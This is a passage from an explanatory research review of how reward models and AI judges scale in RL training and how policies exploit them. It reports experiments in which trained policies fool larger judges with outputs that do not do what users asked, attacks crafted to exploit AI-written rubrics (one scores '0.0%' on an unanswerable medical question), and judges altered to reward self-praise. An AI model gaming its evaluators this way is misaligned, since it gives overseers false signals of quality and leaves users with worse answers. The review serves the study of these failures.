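| 0.6B | Near the end | −35 (−134 to 49) |
| 1.7B | Near the end | +113 (43 to 176) |
| 4B | About 320 | +135 (49 to 241) |
| 8B | About 130 | +302 (158 to 573) |

With reasoning judges, the larger policies peaked earlier and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter policy's gold rating fell from 803 at step 320 to 501 at step 460, while its rating from the judge used to train it rose from 1,808 to 1,972. The two ratings are on separate scales, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but their movement in opposite directions is consistent with the policy exploiting its judge.

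With answer-only judges, larger policies kept improving. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at step 450, close to the end of the run. The policies and the judge were the same size as in the runs with reasoning judges, so the resource gap alone cannot explain the early decline in those runs. The cause lies in how the judges were trained, how they answered, or both. The experiment can't separate these because the two kinds of judge differed in both.

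### Judges larger than the policy

Raychev and colleagues also held the policy at 4 billion parameters and varied the judge. To reduce the effect of lucky snapshots, they averaged each run's five highest gold ratings. With answer-only judges, this average was 1,467 for a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,513 for an 8-billion one and 1,630 for a 14-billion one, so enlarging the judge still helped after it was bigger than the policy. Results with reasoning judges were less regular, and the average fell from 1,488 with the 8-billion-parameter judge to 1,437 with the 14-billion one.

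The researchers summarized all 16 pairings with a formula in which each doubling in size adds a fixed number of Elo points. With answer-only judges, doubling the policy added 176 points and doubling the judge added 136, equivalent to winning about 73% and 69% of comparisons. With reasoning judges, the gains were 119 and 116. The formula has six coefficients for only 16 runs, so its close fit is not surprising, and the gains may not continue outside the sizes tested. Above the policy's size, the measured gain from doubling an answer-only judge was about 90 points, less than the fitted 136.

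The best way to split a fixed number of parameters between policy and judge depended on the type of judge. With 12 billion parameters to split, an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion answer-only judge scored 1,645, compared with 1,513 when the sizes were swapped. With reasoning judges, the smaller policy and larger judge did better, scoring 1,488 against 1,402. The pairings had the same total parameters but used different amounts of compute, because a reasoning judge generates much more text.

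Larger evaluators also gave better results in experiments with reward models that output only a number, though not on every task. NVIDIA trained reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and used each to train a policy with the same recipe. According to *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), the policy trained with the largest reward model scored best on a chat benchmark after a correction for style, and its accuracy on competition mathematics was about 3% higher. Coding results differed by less than 1%. Training with the smallest reward model mainly made the policy's answers longer.

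Hou and colleagues compared reward models with 9 and 32 billion parameters. The larger one was better for mathematics, science and programming, but the smaller one was clearly better on a benchmark of open-ended questions. The researchers suggest that the larger model may have learned more of the noise in people's preferences. If so, extra parameters would need cleaner data to be useful.

### Test accuracy and usefulness in training

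Developers would normally choose between evaluators by testing them on a fixed set of labeled answers. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, this would often have led to the wrong choice. Reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than answer-only judges did at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained by the answer-only judge reached the higher gold rating. Policies trained by answer-only judges also fell less from their peak by the end of training, by an average of 60 points, compared with 130 for those trained by reasoning judges.

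One reason for the reversal may be that people, not the policy, wrote the test stories. Raychev and colleagues also show algebraically that two judges with the same error rate can push a policy in different directions, because one mislabeled pair may change the policy much more than another. They did not measure how much of the reversal this effect explains.

Test accuracy was somewhat useful. Training a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge on the gold labels improved its skill without adding parameters. The policy it trained reached a peak rating of 961, roughly double the 476 reached using the same model off the shelf.

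All these results depend on one gold judge, an answer-only Qwen3 model that may have shared preferences with the answer-only judges it had labeled data for. As a check, a different and larger Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of training. It chose the answer-only side in 42 pairs (52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%), which neither confirms nor rules out an advantage.

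The gold judge may also have had weaknesses of its own. In one pairing, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated snapshot under an answer-only judge opened with the same line, yet the gold judge rated them highly. Each curve comes from a single training run, and another run might have peaked at a different step.

### Is it the gap or the judge?

Wang compared two explanations, that exploitation depends on the judge's lead over the policy or that it depends mainly on the judge's own quality, by choosing pairings of policy and judge for which they made different predictions. Under the first explanation, a developer who enlarges the policy must also enlarge the judge, whereas under the second, a good judge could serve policies of many sizes.

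One comparison paired a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with a 3-billion-parameter judge, and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a 7-billion-parameter judge. The smaller judge had the larger lead over its policy, both in parameters (6.3 times as many, compared with 4.9) and in measured skill, but the larger judge was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If a judge's lead over its policy determined how long it stayed reliable, the 3-billion-parameter judge should have lasted at least as long as the 7-billion-parameter one.

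The smaller judge failed sooner. Wang tracked the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted and expressed its rise as a percentage of the largest possible rise. The 3-billion-parameter judge reached 50% after about 26 training steps and leveled off at 82%. The 7-billion-parameter judge took about 90 steps and leveled off at 41%. A second comparison, also planned in advance, showed the same pattern.

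Making the policy larger had no consistent effect. The two policies ended up fooling the 7-billion-parameter judge at similar rates, 37% for the smaller and 41% for the larger. The larger policy fooled the 3-billion-parameter judge less often, at 65% compared with 82% for the smaller.

Within each model family, the larger judge resisted better, but judges of about the same size varied widely between families. With the same small policy, the level was 37% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, 67% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and 85% for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 judge.

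The judges answered yes or no without reasoning, and twelve pairings were too few to rule out an effect of the gap between policy and judge. Only one judge had fewer parameters than its policy, and it could solve the problems about as well as the policy could. The experiment leaves open whether exploitation worsens once a policy is clearly more capable than its judge, as Kenton and colleagues suggest.

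### A growing policy and a fixed evaluator

In the language-model experiments that varied policy size, used a separate evaluator and had a gold measure, larger policies usually reached higher gold reward with the same evaluator. Enlarging only the policy can therefore improve results even as it widens the resource gap. Reinforcement learning contributes less to a larger policy, however, because the policy starts closer to the best result it can reach by training against that evaluator.

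Larger policies sometimes exploit a fixed evaluator sooner, as Raychev and colleagues found in 2026, but Gao and colleagues did not find this in 2022. The 2022 study located peaks by KL divergence and the 2026 study by training steps, but this difference alone does not explain the disagreement. The larger policy in the 2022 study moved more slowly per step, so counting steps would have put its peak later and widened the disagreement.

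The difference may depend on how much skill it takes to exploit an evaluator's weaknesses. In the medical experiments, the judges' most common mistake was to give full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion. A small policy can write incomplete answers as easily as a large one, which would explain why exploitation grew at the same rate for all three sizes. Only the larger networks found the strategy of stopping the car on the highway ramp. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly. If the explanation is right, trials with small policies will reveal only the weaknesses that are easy to exploit.

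In these experiments, researchers tracked exploitation in policies with up to 32 billion parameters, while NVIDIA's Ultra has 550 billion. In its own training runs, NVIDIA observed that its larger policies increasingly exploited smaller reward models. This suggests that policy size matters more at that scale, but the runs were not a controlled comparison.

Developers who enlarge a policy also can't assume that the old stopping point still works. In the story-writing experiments with the reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked about 190 steps earlier than the 4-billion-parameter one.

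## How much do more data, reasoning and better rubrics improve an evaluator?

Besides enlarging an evaluator, developers can train it on more comparisons, let it reason before judging, collect several verdicts on each answer, or give it a better rubric. All of these add data, labor or compute to the evaluator's side of the resource gap. They usually also narrow the skill gap on a fixed test, but they affect the proxy-gold gap during training much less reliably.

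### More comparisons

In September 2026, three MIT researchers derived a limit on how much a policy can gain from a given number of comparisons. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the evaluator and *K* is the divergence budget, the largest KL divergence the policy is allowed, in nats.

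The derivation assumes a large stock of possible answers whose gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that moves *K* nats can gain at most σ√(2*K*), however good its evaluator is. The data impose a separate limit. *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* different answers and give no information about the rest, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of the compared answers that suit the prompt. The expected maximum of *m* draws from a normal distribution is at most σ√(2 log *m*), which grows slowly, from 3.0σ for 100 draws to 4.3σ for 10,000. The lower of the two limits applies. The researchers also constructed a dataset and a policy whose gain grows at this rate, so the bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor.

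The two limits meet where *K* is about log *M*, so, ignoring constants, the data needed grows exponentially with the budget. A smaller budget leaves some of the evaluator's information unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

| Useful divergence budget | Comparisons needed | Gain relative to 5 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | About 150 | 1 |
| 10 nats | About 22,000 | 1.41 |
| 15 nats | About 3.3 million | 1.73 |

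The counts aren't literal, because the constants depend on how much a comparison on one prompt helps with another, but the growth rate is still informative. By this formula, a developer with a million comparisons, roughly what Meta collected for Llama 2, would gain only about 8% more from having ten million.

To test the law, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labeled by the gold model. Each small model picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to a prompt, and the researchers recorded the highest average gold reward it reached. A curve in √log *M* explained 97% to 99% of the variation across data sizes. When added noise flipped about a third of the labels, the curve still explained about 95% of the variation.

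For the smallest model, a curve in log *M* fit almost as well as one in √log *M* (99.0% against 99.2%), while one in √*M* explained 80% and a straight line 57%. The experiment gives stronger evidence of diminishing returns than of the exact square root. It also involved no human preferences or policy training. Choosing the best of 8,192 answers corresponds to only about 8 nats. The theorem assumes that developers choose the comparisons in advance, so it doesn't cover evaluators retrained on a policy's newer answers.

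Developers may get more from their data by choosing which answers to compare. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) traces overoptimization to the top of the quality range, where evaluators can't reliably tell excellent answers from great ones. A policy rarely writes excellent answers before training, so a random sample of its output gives an evaluator few examples from which to learn the difference.

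### Reasoning before the verdict

Earlier studies often found that judges do better on fixed tests when they reason first. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such judges also train better policies. Its gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and Qwen3 models learned to judge from these scores. Some, with up to 14 billion parameters, learned to give the score immediately. Others, with up to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and then trained by reinforcement learning, with more reward the closer their scores were to the gold judge's.

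Three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters were then trained against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. With answer-only judges, every policy eventually showed severe reward hacking. Its score from the training judge approached the maximum while its score from the gold judge fell. Using a larger answer-only judge delayed this decline but didn't prevent it. With reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

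The rapid rise turned out to be another form of exploitation. The researchers read 100 outputs from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy had settled on a kind of output that the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored highly even though it did not do what the user had asked. The researchers added rules targeting this behavior to the gold judge's instructions, but the judge still failed to detect it.

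The same outputs fooled a judge that had played no part in the training. On the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, compared with 92.4% for OpenAI's o3, a far more capable model, and 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but a second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 86.2%, close to o3's 86.8%. The two Qwen policies did not perform as well.

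The policy exploited the gold judge even though the judge had about 15 times as many parameters. A policy doesn't need to be more capable than its judge to fool it. This one produced more than a million graded answers during training, and each update made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The judge grading them had fixed parameters and assessed each answer without any record of the others. An exploit found this way against a small judge will also work against a larger one with the same weakness. The two judges here probably shared weaknesses because the small one had learned to reason from the large one. GPT-4.1 also comes from OpenAI, so the experiment doesn't show whether other companies' judges have the same weakness.

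The result also shows that gold measures can mislead. If the researchers had looked only at the scores, they would have concluded that training with the 4-billion-parameter judge had produced an excellent policy.

Liu, Yu and colleagues also trained the judges in several ways and measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a scale where 100 is perfect.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' result under the gold judge |
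|---|---|---|
| 14B, answer-only | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, answer-only, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning first copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8B, reasoning first copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | High scores |

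Agreement did not predict the outcome, but the successful judges had all copied the gold judge's reasoning. In the story-writing experiments, the reasoning judges had learned to reason by reinforcement learning, without a teacher's reasoning to copy, which may help explain why they did worse than the answer-only judges.

One possible mechanism, identified in *RightDiff* (2026), is that a judge rewarded only for picking the right winner can learn to guess from superficial cues and write a plausible explanation afterwards. Over 200 training steps, judges earned similar rewards for their verdicts whether or not they got an extra reward for naming the right differences between two answers. But without the extra reward, their stated reasons matched the real differences less and less.

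Longer reasoning also helped. An 8-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold judge rose from 79.9 with an average of 43 tokens of reasoning to 86.0 with 200 and 89.3 with 982. Of the policies trained with these three judges, those trained with the briefest one showed the most severe hacking. Training took substantial compute, with 32 GPUs to train each policy and another 32 to run its reasoning judge. Comparing answers in pairs made training about six times slower.

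### More verdicts on each answer

A judge's verdicts vary between attempts, so developers can also spend compute on collecting several and combining them. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge built for this purpose. For each question, it writes its own principles for a good answer, critiques the candidate answers against them, and scores each from 1 to 10. Adding up an answer's scores from 32 attempts gives a total between 32 and 320, which separates similar answers more finely than a single score can. The researchers also trained a small reward model to recognize sound critiques, so they could discard poor ones before adding up the scores.

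On a standard test, 32 votes from the 27-billion-parameter judge matched a single verdict from a 671-billion-parameter model trained the same way. With the filter, the judge got its best results from only 8 votes. The smaller judge needs less memory, but 32 of its verdicts take more computation than one verdict of the same length from the larger model, because 32 × 27 billion is 864 billion, which is more than 671 billion.

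Voting reduces random errors but can reinforce consistent ones. If a judge is right 70% of the time on one kind of question and its errors are independent, a majority of nine votes is right 90% of the time. If the judge is right only 40% of the time on another kind of question, the majority is right 27% of the time. Gao and colleagues found that random noise mostly slows a policy's progress, while consistent errors on unfamiliar answers cause gold reward to fall.

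The two kinds of error affected policies differently in an experiment with factual questions. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports 814 training runs in which models with 7 to 8 billion parameters learned to answer from memory or abstain. When a judge rewarded a single wrong answer, the policy memorized it for that question only. But when one judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, its policy refused to answer 98% of new questions of that kind. These refusals were not visible in the overall accuracy and abstention rates.

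The judge's factual knowledge helped surprisingly little in these runs, correcting about one answer per hundred questions. The policy scored just as well against the answer key when Yue and Vance removed the judge and instead rewarded the policy for giving the answer it had produced most often before training. The finding applies to recalling facts and may not extend to tasks where an answer's quality depends on reasoning or style.

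Calibrating a judge's confidence is an alternative to voting that takes less compute. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) rewards a policy with a judge's estimate of the probability that an answer is correct, adjusted to match how often such answers are correct. Over 100 steps of training a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy, so the usual proxy-gold gap, in which reward exceeds accuracy, never opened. That is a short test, since the policy that fooled gpt-oss-120b needed several hundred steps before its scores rose sharply.

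A more accurate reward also can't help when every answer in a group deserves the same score. In the same experiment, 57% of the groups of eight answers were either all correct or all incorrect, so the policy would have learned nothing from them even with a perfect evaluator.

### Better rubrics

Rubrics could improve a judge more directly, because they specify what to look for. In tests by the DeepSeek-GRM team, principles that GPT-4o wrote for itself barely changed its accuracy on difficult chat comparisons (75.9%, against 76.1% without them). When the team kept only principles that had led to correct verdicts, accuracy rose to 77.8%. The smaller Gemma-2-27B improved from 59.1% to 64.0% with its own principles and to 68.0% with selected ones. Good criteria help, but selecting them this way requires already knowing the correct verdicts.

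*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests whether rubrics written by AI models can be exploited. Each task pairs a small set of documents with a question they can't settle, so an honest answer has to say so. One model writes a rubric from the question and documents. Claude Opus 5 then reads the rubric and writes an attack, which is an answer meant to maximize the score. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the attack and an honest answer against the rubric. The attack succeeds if it scores at least as high as the honest answer and violates the task's list of permitted and prohibited claims. Claude Opus 5 also judges whether the attack violates that list.

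One task required an exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the documents reported no prevention trials. The rubric gave full credit for "0.0%", on the reasoning that no trials meant no chance of benefit. An answer that gave this figure scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

Across 150 tasks, the attacker exploited 8% to 15% of the rubrics written by frontier models, 17% to 18% of those by mid-range models and 26% of those by the small GPT-5.4-mini. The rates also fell between successive releases, from 13% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 8% for Opus 5, from 18% for Sonnet 4.6 to 13% for Sonnet 5, and from 15% for GPT-5.5 to 10% for the strongest GPT-5.6 model. Rubric writers therefore seem to be improving, but these comparisons all used the same attacker, and in practice policies improve too.

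The tasks can be graded. On 45 especially difficult ones, where the attacker beat at least 36% of every model's rubrics, it beat none of the rubrics based on the lists of permitted and prohibited claims. But the measured rates depend heavily on the final check. When Qin and colleagues changed only this check, keeping one model's rubrics, answers and scores, the success rate on the difficult tasks rose from 33% to 76% in one case and to 67% in another. The ranking of models is therefore probably more informative than the percentages. The attacker could also read the rubric, while a policy in training usually has to discover the rubric's flaws by trial and error.

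How quickly a policy makes such discoveries depends on the flaw. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) altered a rubric judge, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, to give a bonus to answers with a chosen feature, such as certain words, a special format, a blessing or self-praise. They tried four features on two sets of tasks, and a 4-billion-parameter policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations. The exploitation began anywhere from training step 68 to step 478.

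Exploitation began sooner when the feature was already more common in good answers. The researchers measured this over the first 60 training steps with an odds ratio, the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a poor one does. Exploitation began by step 116 when the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.1, but took at least 460 steps when it was below 0.6. Ordinary training makes good answers more frequent, and the feature becomes more frequent with them, so the policy encounters the bonus more often.

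Once the policy had found a feature, its use spread rapidly, except for the special format. The untrained policy could produce this format on request only 66% of the time, compared with 95% or more for the other features. This fits the explanation that some weaknesses take more skill to exploit, and suggests that a stronger policy would have exploited the format faster.

The damage extended to tests that were not part of training. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical questions, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the ordinary judge, and 36.1 after training with a judge that rewarded self-praise.

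Developers can also pair a rubric with a stronger judge, but Mahmoud and colleagues found limits to this. Their weak judge made about seven times as many exploitable errors as their strong one, yet both made the same kinds of errors in nearly the same proportions. Even the strong judge couldn't compensate for what the rubrics left out. Judges given the rubrics preferred the trained policy's answers, while judges without them preferred the original model's. Because most of the criteria rewarded including something, the policy learned to give more complete answers, but these were also less accurate, less relevant and less concise.

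Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) got better results in *Rubric Curriculum RL* by comparing answers in pairs and changing the criteria as training went on. People preferred the resulting policy's creative writing to the original model's 70.5% of the time. Changing the criteria makes it harder for a policy to overfit to any one of them, but the experiment combines changing criteria with pairwise comparison, so the headline results don't show how much each contributed.

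### Do test scores predict useful training?

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder version of the RewardBench test. Evaluators scored about 20 percentage points lower on it than on the original. The best average in June 2025 was 77.2%, from Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed closely by specialized reward models with 27 and 70 billion parameters. Checking whether an answer followed precise instructions was the hardest part, with a top score of 55.3%. These figures predate the current generation of models, so today's best evaluators would probably score higher.

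Part of the drop comes from the format. In the first RewardBench, an evaluator chooses between two answers, while in most of the second it has to find the one good answer among four. If its errors were independent, an evaluator that picks the better of two answers 92% of the time would find the best of four only 78% of the time (0.92³), because it has to prefer that answer to each of three others. A lower score therefore doesn't mean evaluators have become less skilled.

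RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a reward model will do in best-of-*n* selection, but they are a poor guide to reinforcement learning. Across 113 reward models, the score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers each model picked from 16 candidates. In training runs with 17 reward models, the benchmark identified the worst evaluators, but those scoring from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies. Some high-scoring reward models produced clearly worse policies because they came from a different base model than the policy or were trained on different prompts.

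*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation. An evaluator's accuracy depends only on how it ranks answers, but the speed at which a policy learns from it also depends on how far apart the scores are. In basic reinforcement learning, the update for each answer is proportional to its reward minus the policy's average reward. If an evaluator gives nearly the same reward to everything the policy is likely to write, the updates are tiny and the policy barely improves, even if the ranking is perfect.

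Suppose one evaluator gives a poor, a good and an excellent answer rewards of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. It ranks every pair correctly, but no reward is more than 0.01 from the average. A second evaluator gives the same answers 0, 1.0 and 0.9. It ranks one of the three pairs incorrectly, but it pushes the policy away from the poor answer about 60 times as strongly. The spread of rewards also depends on the policy, because an evaluator may give clearly different rewards to a weak model's answers but nearly identical rewards to a strong model's. GRPO reduces this problem by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, but this also magnifies any noise in small differences.

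The benefit of training a judge also depends on how long the policy trains against it. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the policy reached a higher peak gold rating with a reasoning judge trained on the gold labels than with the same model off the shelf. By step 460, however, the policy trained with the off-the-shelf judge was ahead, with a gold rating of 542 against 501.

A fixed test also can't show which of an evaluator's errors a policy will encounter. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) used a judge that accepted every answer that lacked the usual box around its final result. A policy primed with this pattern began to exploit the flaw at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. An unprimed policy wrote only 5 in 76,800 attempts and never exploited the flaw, even though the judge was equally inaccurate in both cases.

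Some newer methods therefore test evaluators on the policy's own answers. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) recommends sampling about 16 answers to each of a few hundred prompts and scoring them with both the current reward model and its proposed replacement. Developers then check whether the change in score rises or falls with features such as length. If it rises with length, training with the replacement will probably make the policy's answers longer. To forecast whether quality will improve, developers can check whether the change in score also rises with a stronger judge's scores. The forecast becomes less reliable as training changes the policy, so developers have to repeat the test on fresh answers.

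## Is checking easier than producing, and does that advantage last?

The main reason to expect evaluators to keep up with policies is that many answers are easier to check than to produce. Where this is true, an evaluator can grade a policy more capable than itself, so the resource gap can widen while the skill gap stays small. Language models have this advantage on many tasks, but in several experiments it shrank as the models producing the answers improved.

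### Factoring and the class NP

Factoring is the usual example of a problem whose answer is easier to check than to find. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers and gives you the product, recovering the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second because you only have to multiply them (*Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, 2024). Encryption on the internet depends on this difference.

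Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, makes the idea precise. The class P contains yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The class NP contains yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a *certificate*, a piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. If the question is whether a sudoku puzzle has a solution, a completed grid is the certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most researchers believe NP is larger, which would mean that some solutions are quick to check but slow to find.

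A problem in NP is guaranteed to have a short, checkable proof only when the answer is "yes". A completed grid proves that a puzzle has a solution, but there may be no short proof that a puzzle has none. Safety checks often involve showing that something doesn't exist. One security hole is enough to prove that a program is insecure, but proving that it is secure requires ruling out every hole, which no single example can do.

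### Wei's argument about easy checks

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The best tasks for training have five properties:

- People agree on what a good answer is.
- Checking an answer takes seconds.
- Developers can check many answers at once.
- The result of the check closely follows the answer's real quality.
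- The check can rank answers as well as pass or fail them.

Wei predicted that AI would solve any solvable problem with all five properties within a few years.

He also describes tasks without this advantage. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet proposed in one sentence could take years to test. Developers can sometimes make checking easier by doing work in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and a good test suite saves a programmer from reading the code. AI labs do the same kind of advance work when they build training environments.

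As evidence, Wei notes that nearly all the popular AI benchmarks of the previous decade were easy to check and that AI had solved most of them. This is partly a selection effect, because hard-to-check benchmarks rarely become popular, which leaves few hard-to-check tasks to compare. Wei's argument implies that policies improve fastest where evaluators are already good, but not that evaluators will get better at judging essays or research plans, even if training on mathematics and code makes policies better at writing them.

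### Answers without a certificate

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the intuition that checking is easier than producing comes from a biased sample of problems. NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture that P and NP differ supports only the claim that checking is easier than producing among problems that are easy to check.

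His counterexample is a program that halts, meaning it eventually stops running. Anyone can write one, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. Commenters objected that this compares the easiest case of producing with the hardest cases of checking. Someone who asks for a program that halts can reject any program they can't follow, or demand a proof that it halts. Another example from the same discussion is a product of exactly two primes. Making one takes a single multiplication, while recognizing one generally requires factoring it. But whoever made the number knows the two primes and can provide them as a certificate.

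Much then depends on whether a certificate exists. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth argues that most real problems have none, and is less optimistic about checking work done by AI than Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. If an AI gave Wentworth a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator was the best one for him, he couldn't check it, because he doesn't understand his own long-term values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them are right. A medical paper alone rarely contains enough information to establish its result, though a reader can look for signs of made-up data. For software, writing a formal statement of what the code should do can take as much work as writing the code. The Qwen Team claims that checking is now the harder part for coding agents.

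One answer to these examples is that checking can be hard and still be much easier than doing the work. A buyer who overlooks a refrigerator's faults still does better than one who tries to build a refrigerator. A commenter on Wentworth's first post added that people can delegate work if they have a meaningful chance of catching faults. They also noted that once someone has found a security hole, others can usually confirm it quickly, which is also the reasoning behind using debate between models to help a judge. Others replied that confirming one fault doesn't show there are no others, and that an adversary will look for the faults a checker misses.

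Reinforcement learning is closer to the adversarial case, even when the policy has no intention to deceive. A contractor caught cheating once may lose the client, but a policy whose bad answer is rejected goes on to produce others, and training reinforces any that the evaluator accepts. A fair chance of catching each fault therefore protects less in training than in ordinary delegation.

### Measuring the advantage

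Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the intuition into a measurement. A model answers each question many times, an evaluator (often the same model) scores the answers, and the researchers keep those with high scores. They then calculate

generation-verification gap = accuracy of the kept answers − accuracy of all answers

A larger gap is *better* for the evaluator, unlike the skill gap or the proxy-gold gap. Because an already accurate model leaves little room for improvement, the researchers also divide the gap by the largest gain possible:

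relative gap = gap / (1 − accuracy of all answers)

They calculate this for each question and average the results. In the invented example from the beginning, filtering raises the accuracy of policy A's answers from 60% to 83%, a gap of 23 points and a relative gap of 0.57. For the stronger policy B, accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, a gap of 6 points and a relative gap of 0.32. The smaller gaps for policy B show the evaluator's decline, even though the share of accepted answers that were right is slightly higher.

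Song and colleagues tested models from seven families on school and competition mathematics, with 128 answers per question. For the smallest models, such as Qwen-2 with 0.5 billion parameters, nearly every checking method gave a gap of zero or less. These models could solve some problems but couldn't reliably pick out their own correct answers. When larger models reasoned before scoring each answer, the relative gap rose roughly with the logarithm of pretraining compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend, and neither did the relative gap under some other checking methods.

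A task that is easy to check in theory can still be hard for a model to check. In one study, researchers tested models on 4×4 sudoku puzzles, which a short program could check instantly. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved 2.1% of them, and having it filter its own answers did not improve this. The 72-billion-parameter version solved 8.8%, and filtering raised this to about 26%. The researchers suggest that most models had seen examples of checking mathematics, but not sudoku, in their training data.

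More recent work has found the advantage on harder and less objective tasks. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check each step of their own solutions to difficult open-ended mathematics problems, and scored their verdicts against those of human annotators. All three judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. A checker that approved every step would score exactly the share written correctly, so a model beats that score only if it catches more wrong steps than it rejects correct ones.

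For creative writing, Motwani and colleagues had Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters write several stories for a prompt, compare every pair and select the best one. GPT-5.2 picked the selected stories over single attempts more than half the time, even when the Qwen3 model had only two stories to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model.

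### What happens to the advantage during training

When a model trains on the answers it approves, checking loses its advantage over producing. Song and colleagues had models with 7 to 72 billion parameters answer school mathematics questions, keep the answers they judged correct, train on them and repeat the process. The advantage fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of every size. The trained models were more likely to find a right answer in a few attempts but less likely to in many attempts. Their answers had become less varied, perhaps because the models had rejected some that were unusual but correct.

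The advantage did not prevent exploitation in the story-writing experiments either. When Motwani and colleagues trained a policy against a fixed rubric, its reward rose almost to the maximum, but its stories did not consistently improve on the original model's. When they used their method of changing the criteria, the gains continued for more than 1,000 steps. The judge was a frozen copy of the original model throughout, so it could detect qualities that training against the fixed rubric failed to produce.

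The advantage also depends on which model produces the answers. When Song and colleagues kept the evaluator fixed and used a more capable policy, the advantage shrank. It grew again when they used a more capable evaluator. Zhou and colleagues similarly found, across 15 models and 12 benchmarks, that stronger models' mistakes are harder to detect. On one set of fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering answers with GPT-4o reduced the accuracy difference between Gemma models with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters from 10.3 points to 2.5. The smaller model gained more because its mistakes were easier to detect.

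Using a stronger evaluator helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On these, an evaluator's accuracy rose almost in a straight line with its own ability to solve the problems (correlation above 0.9). Accuracy here is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so guessing scores 50%. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy leveled off at around 65%. At both extremes of difficulty, GPT-4o improved the pool of answers little more than the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B. Even weak evaluators recognized right answers to easy problems, while neither evaluator helped much on the hardest ones.

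Zhou and colleagues found that evaluators often solved the problem themselves and compared their solution with the one they were grading, which explains some of these failures. On hard problems, when evaluators wrongly rejected a correct answer, their own solution contained a mistake 39% of the time. An evaluator that checks an answer by solving the problem again has no advantage over the policy, because checking then requires the same skill as producing the answer.

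### Models that produce better than they check

Some models can produce answers that they can't reliably check. On hard reasoning problems in ordinary language, Zhou and colleagues' evaluators did worse than random guessing. Training can also improve the two skills at different rates. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with three small Qwen2.5 models. They trained one copy of each model to solve mathematics problems and another to judge whether its own solutions were correct, each for 1,000 steps using an answer key. They then tested how accurately each copy judged a different model's solutions.

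| Model size | Checking accuracy before training | After training to solve | After training to check |
|---|---|---|---|
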